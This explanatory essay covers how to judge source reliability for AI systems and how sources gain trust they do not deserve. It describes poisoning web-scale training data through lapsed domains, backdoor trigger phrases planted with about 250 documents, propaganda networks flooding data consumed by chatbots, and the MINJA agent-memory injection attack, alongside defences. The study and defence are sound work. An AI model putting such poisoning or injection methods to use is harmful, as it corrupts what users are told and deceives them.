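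Havas later settled, so the FTC now has orders against all six of the biggest agencies. By early October 2026, appeal judges had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

The orders bind advertising agencies, not AI developers, but the FTC's worry about a shared standard would also apply to AI. If most developers licensed the same ratings, an outlet with an undeserved low score would lose its influence on all their models at once, and users would have no rival system whose answers might reveal the mistake.

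### Background checks instead of a number

A written description of an outlet can include what a single score leaves out. Schlichtkrull's version, called a media background check, covers who owns and funds the outlet, whom it writes for, its known biases and the fact-checks it has failed. It can also note that an outlet is untrustworthy on particular topics, such as healthcare or news about one of its advertisers. Schlichtkrull saw a popular chatbot retrieve an article from Syrian state news and then deny that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. A note about who runs the outlet might have prevented the denial.

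Schlichtkrull tested whether language models could write these checks, using the reports from Media Bias/Fact Check as the standard. GPT-3.5 included 22.7% of the facts in the reports when it worked from memory and 26.1% when it could use Google results. With the same change, the small model Llama 3 8B went from 24.4% to 25.1%. Schlichtkrull writes that searching "greatly improves performance", which seems too strong for gains of 3.4 and 0.7 points. GPT-3.5 contradicted about 6% of the facts and Llama about 11%. The most common omissions were names, such as an outlet's editor. The scoring was imperfect, since the original reports scored only 84.1% against themselves.

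Even these incomplete checks helped readers. Eleven researchers in language technology answered questions about controversial subjects and known misinformation, each with two search results that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 2.88 without a background check and 1.95 with one, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The questions also seemed somewhat easier to answer with a check, but that difference could have been due to chance.

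The same people then compared pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from a single retrieved document, with and without a background check on its source. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other in 26. On a five-point scale of how misled they would feel, they gave the answer with the check 1.57 and the other 2.58. When asked which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, they chose the one with the check 69 times and the other 56 times. Schlichtkrull reports this difference as significant, but a split that close could easily be due to chance.

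These participants gave their impressions of the answers, and nobody scored whether the answers were correct. GPT-4 also never received a numerical score for the source in this experiment. The experiment therefore supports giving models information about their sources, but it doesn't show whether a paragraph works better than a number.

A paragraph also takes more tokens than a score. The reports average about 300 tokens, so including one for each of ten retrieved documents would add about 3,000 tokens to the prompt. A paragraph also can't go straight into Bayes' rule. The model has to turn it into a degree of trust and then act on that trust, and models often fail to act fully on their own judgments of a source.

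Background checks also rely on sources that may be unreliable. Checking those sources would require further background checks, and so on without end. Schlichtkrull accepts that the method can establish trust only for someone who already trusts some sources.

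## How sources can earn trust they do not deserve

A publisher's errors may change once it is rated, because a score that affects advertising, search results or AI answers gives the publisher a reason to raise it. Raters can reduce their own honest errors by checking more claims, but a dishonest source can adapt to the checks. If raters give points for a corrections page, the source will add one. If they check its political coverage but not its health coverage, it can be careful only about politics.

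Trusting a source usually means assuming that the same people still control its name, that its record predicts its next report, that sources that agree with each other reached their views independently, and that the people who judged its earlier reports did so honestly. A source can gain undeserved trust when any of these assumptions is false.

### Taking over or copying a name

If a website's owner lets its domain registration lapse, anyone can buy the name, while the links, ratings and reputation attached to it remain. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how this affected training data. Many large image collections were only lists of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded their own copies of the pictures. If a domain had changed hands since the maintainers made the list, users received whatever the new owner had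 put there.

Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections for \$60, and at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten collections for \$1,000. Older collections were easier to attack because more of their domains had lapsed. The researchers knew of no real attack on a collection of this size, and six of the ten later adopted the checks they recommended.

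A reliability score tied to a domain name has the same weakness. Someone who bought a respected newspaper's old domain would inherit its record, and a model trained with web addresses would receive the new owner's text under the old label. Starting a new record whenever the domain changes owners would prevent this, but an honest newspaper could also lose its record if it forgot to renew its domain or moved to another one.

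Imitating a trusted outlet is cheaper than buying its name. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio to make Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, appear to compare Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Liao and Cao's tests of vision-language models show why imitation can work. An outlet's logo or web domain alone could outweigh the quality of an article's sourcing, while a named author or the page layout could not.

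A false claim can also gain trust when an honest source repeats it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited a group of pro-Kremlin sites. A reader or a model that would distrust those sites might still trust their claims when they appear on Wikipedia.

A source with a bad record can escape it by changing its name. With a Beta(1,1) prior, a site with 2 true reports and 18 false ones has a mean trust of 0.14, but under a new name it would start at 0.50. Starting every newcomer at Beta(1,4), with a mean of 0.20, removes most of that advantage. But it also means that honest newcomers would need 15 true reports in a row, instead of 3, to reach a mean trust of 0.80.

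### How much text an attacker needs

In a large collection, 0.01% can be a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attackers may need far less. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 of these documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, whereas 0.01% would have been about 15,000 documents.

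An unrated site that supplies only a millionth of the data may therefore still do harm. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can implant a false belief. No clean document contradicted what the models learned about the trigger phrase, while a false claim about vaccines competes with many true ones. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false beliefs usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to take hold. A false claim about an obscure village that nobody else writes about may meet as little contradiction as the trigger phrase did. Further training on clean text can help. It slowly weakened a second attack, which made a model switch from English to German.

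### Betraying a good record

A source can also earn trust honestly and then exploit it. Suppose a website makes 90 true reports about drug interactions, followed by 10 false ones that a manufacturer has paid for. With a uniform Beta prior, mean trust in the site is then 91/102, or 0.89. If the site reported another interaction whose prior probability was 0.30, that probability would rise to 0.78, even though the site's last ten reports were all false.

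One remedy is to give old reports less weight over time. Suppose each new report reduces the weight of the prior and of every older report by a tenth. Trust then falls to 0.35, and the probability of the site's next claim would drop from 0.30 to 0.19. The table also shows what happens if the site goes back to telling the truth.

| Reports, in order | Trust if all reports count equally | Trust if older reports fade |
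|---|---|---|
| 90 true | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 false | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 more false | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 5 more false | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 10 true | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 10 more true | 0.91 | 0.92 |

After 20 true reports, the site scores slightly better than it would have if nothing faded. Forgetting helps consistently bad sources even more. A site that had been wrong 100 times in a row would need only 22 true reports to reach a trust of 0.90, compared with 908 if all reports counted equally.

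Scores for honest sources also become less stable, because the fading rule gives most of the weight to roughly the last ten reports. If a source is consistently right 90% of the time, its score is typically off by about 0.07. If all reports counted equally, the typical error after 100 reports would be about 0.03.

Neither rule stops a source that chooses its lies carefully. Suppose a site repeatedly makes nine true reports on routine matters, then one false report on something valuable. Under equal counting, its trust settles near 0.90. Under the fading rule, its trust is about 0.94 just before each lie and 0.85 just after, so each lie comes when trust is highest. A system could give more weight to errors on important claims, but someone would have to decide which claims are important.

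### One claim on many sites

Some scoring systems treat agreement between sources as evidence of accuracy, so someone who owns several sites can raise their scores by making them agree. In the weighted vote of Hwang and colleagues, for example, sources gain weight by matching the winning answers. Suppose one owner runs seven of ten sites and has all seven answer four out of five questions correctly but give the same false answer to the fifth. The other three sites are always right. The false answer wins the first vote by seven to three, so the owner's sites appear to be right every time and get the maximum weight of 9, while the three accurate sites appear to be right 80% of the time and get a weight of 7.

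Copying can also hide where a claim came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in over 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a label that showed only the web domain would miss the state's role in most of them.

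The researchers also trained the open model Llama 2 13B further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect. The experiment measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper.

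### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI systems this way. According to the online journal Riddle, the French agency Viginum exposed the network's 193 pro-Kremlin websites in February 2024. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that NewsGuard considered influencing AI chatbots to be the network's main goal. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

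Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers as failures even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. They ran their own test with 13 prompts and four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% (34 answers) cited a site in the Pravda network. All 34 came from narrow prompts that closely matched the network's stories, and 14 of them came from prompts that NewsGuard had used.

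Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists, rather than to successful manipulation. Their test used only 13 prompts, so it provides little evidence of how often chatbots make such mistakes in general. Their explanation also doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) gives the example of Russian reports that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mainstream media had not covered the capture because it had not happened. Over eight attempts, Mistral Large's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

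Audits from 2026 used very different questions. GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers about claims by a Russian front group under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, not only Russian ones. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined which sources four AI assistants cited in 18,263 answers about Latvia's election.

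| Audit | Date in 2026 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | January | Chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time |
| Demos | July | About one answer in six supported or amplified the group's claims |
| GDI | October | Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of answers, and Mistral Large in 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | November | Hostile-state sources appeared in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones |
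| Greene and Shapiro | December | Less than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda |

GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim but questioned it. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 48% of the time, and Claude did so 28% of the time. Greene and Shapiro found propaganda even less often in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine than in answers to questions drawn from propaganda. Of the studies that measured whether models repeated claims, theirs is by far the largest, so it is the best guide to what people usually see. Together with GDI's results, it suggests that the Pravda network is a small risk for most questions but a serious one for questions about events it has invented.

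But data voids don't explain all citations of state media. In the Latvian study, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Only 1% of these citations were to Pravda sites, and most of the rest were to openly state-run Russian media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. Because the citations did not increase before the election, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants retrieve sources, not a coordinated campaign.

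*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggests that AI systems draw on state media partly because it is free, while quality newspapers usually charge readers or block AI crawlers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of four chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. These sources appeared more often when the question favoured Russia.

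### False ratings and corrections

Systems that learn from feedback also have to trust the people who give it. Suppose an honest database has 90 correct reports and 10 errors, for a mean trust of 0.89. If a competitor submits 50 false complaints and the system accepts them, the mean falls to 0.60 (91/152). The operator of a dishonest database could likewise raise its score by submitting praise for its wrong answers.

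Lu and colleagues protect their scores from tampering by recording them on a blockchain. When a source supplies documents, it signs a record of the question and the current scores, so anyone can trace a later score update to a real question. This makes it harder to invent questions or secretly change a score, but a person can still ask a real question and lie about whether the answer was correct. In October 2025, recording an update cost 1 to 3 cents per source, so a thousand false ratings would have cost \$11 to \$26 in fees. Higher fees would discourage false ratings, but they would also discourage honest users who gain nothing by giving feedback.

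An AI agent that remembers its conversations may also accept false corrections from users. Singh cites an attack called MINJA, which planted malicious records in agents' memories 76.8% of the time using only ordinary queries.

### Signatures show origin, not truth

Provenance is the record of where data came from and how it has changed. RAND's *Data Provenance* includes digital signatures and hashes among its measures. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. To sign a file, its publisher combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the US National Security Agency recommends signing original datasets and every later revision.

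A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but it doesn't show that the contents are true. Let *o* be the probability that a document really comes from the source it names, *r* that source's reliability and *f* the reliability of a forgery. The reliability to use for the document is then

$$o\,r + (1-o)\,f.$$

Suppose *o* is 0.80 and forgeries are right 30% of the time. A document that names a health agency with a reliability of 0.95 then has an overall reliability of 0.82, and a valid signature would raise this to almost 0.95. If the document names a state outlet with a reliability of 0.40, a signature would raise its overall reliability only from 0.38 to 0.40, but it would still let raters add each false report to the right source's record.

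Signatures can expose an imitation of Digi24, and someone who buys a lapsed domain wouldn't automatically get the old owner's key. But signatures don't help if someone steals the key or buys the company. They also make anonymous reporting harder, and a system that trusts only signed documents would ignore honest websites whose owners can't manage keys. Hashes can reject harmless changes, and Carlini and colleagues note that an image fails the check if it has been resized, cropped or re-encoded.

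### What the other defences cost

A system can limit how much a source with no track record changes its beliefs, as Singh's agent memory does for reports from low-trust channels. This weakens attacks that use new names, but it also makes the system slower to accept true reports from unknown witnesses. If only unproven sources cover a topic, the system can decline to answer, though this makes it less useful. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbot makers instead had their systems refuse fewer questions and search the web, which improved some answers but also spread more misinformation.

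Blocking known bad sites is a stricter limit. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The list reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. It made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claims, though 34 answers are too few to rule out an effect. Other sites may have carried the same stories. Propagandists can also publish elsewhere. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder.

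Counting copied reports as one would reduce the influence of networks of sites that repeat each other. A program can find copies by looking for long shared passages, as Waight and colleagues did, but it may miss paraphrases and translations. It may also merge independent reports. Suppose three hospitals, each with a reliability of 0.80, separately report a side effect that had a prior probability of 0.30. The probability should rise to 0.96, but if the program treats the reports as copies because all three quote the same drug label, the probability will rise only to 0.63.

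Delaying credit until someone has established the truth prevents a source from building a record on unchecked claims. Lu and colleagues' system could support this by letting users report the right answer later. However, waiting for the truth also delays penalties. If checks take 30 days and a trusted site makes ten reports a day, it could publish 300 false reports before its score falls. A limit on how many unchecked reports can benefit from a high score would reduce the damage but also restrict honest sources that publish a lot of news.

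A delay can also protect training data from brief vandalism. Wikipedia's editors undo most malicious edits quickly, but a copy of the site made before the correction keeps the false text. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest waiting before adding recent edits to a copy, and applying trusted moderators' corrections first. This leaves the copy slightly out of date.

Human reviewers can judge cases that automatic rules miss, but they can't read everything. At one minute per article, the Pravda network's output for 2024 would take 60,000 hours to read, or about a year of full-time work for 30 people. Attackers can also waste reviewers' time. Alyukov and colleagues mention a campaign called Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk claims.

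Random checks need less work and make it harder for a source to predict which lies will go undetected. If reviewers check 5% of a source's reports and always recognise a lie, they have a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten lies. Checking 20% raises the chance to 89% but takes four times as much work.
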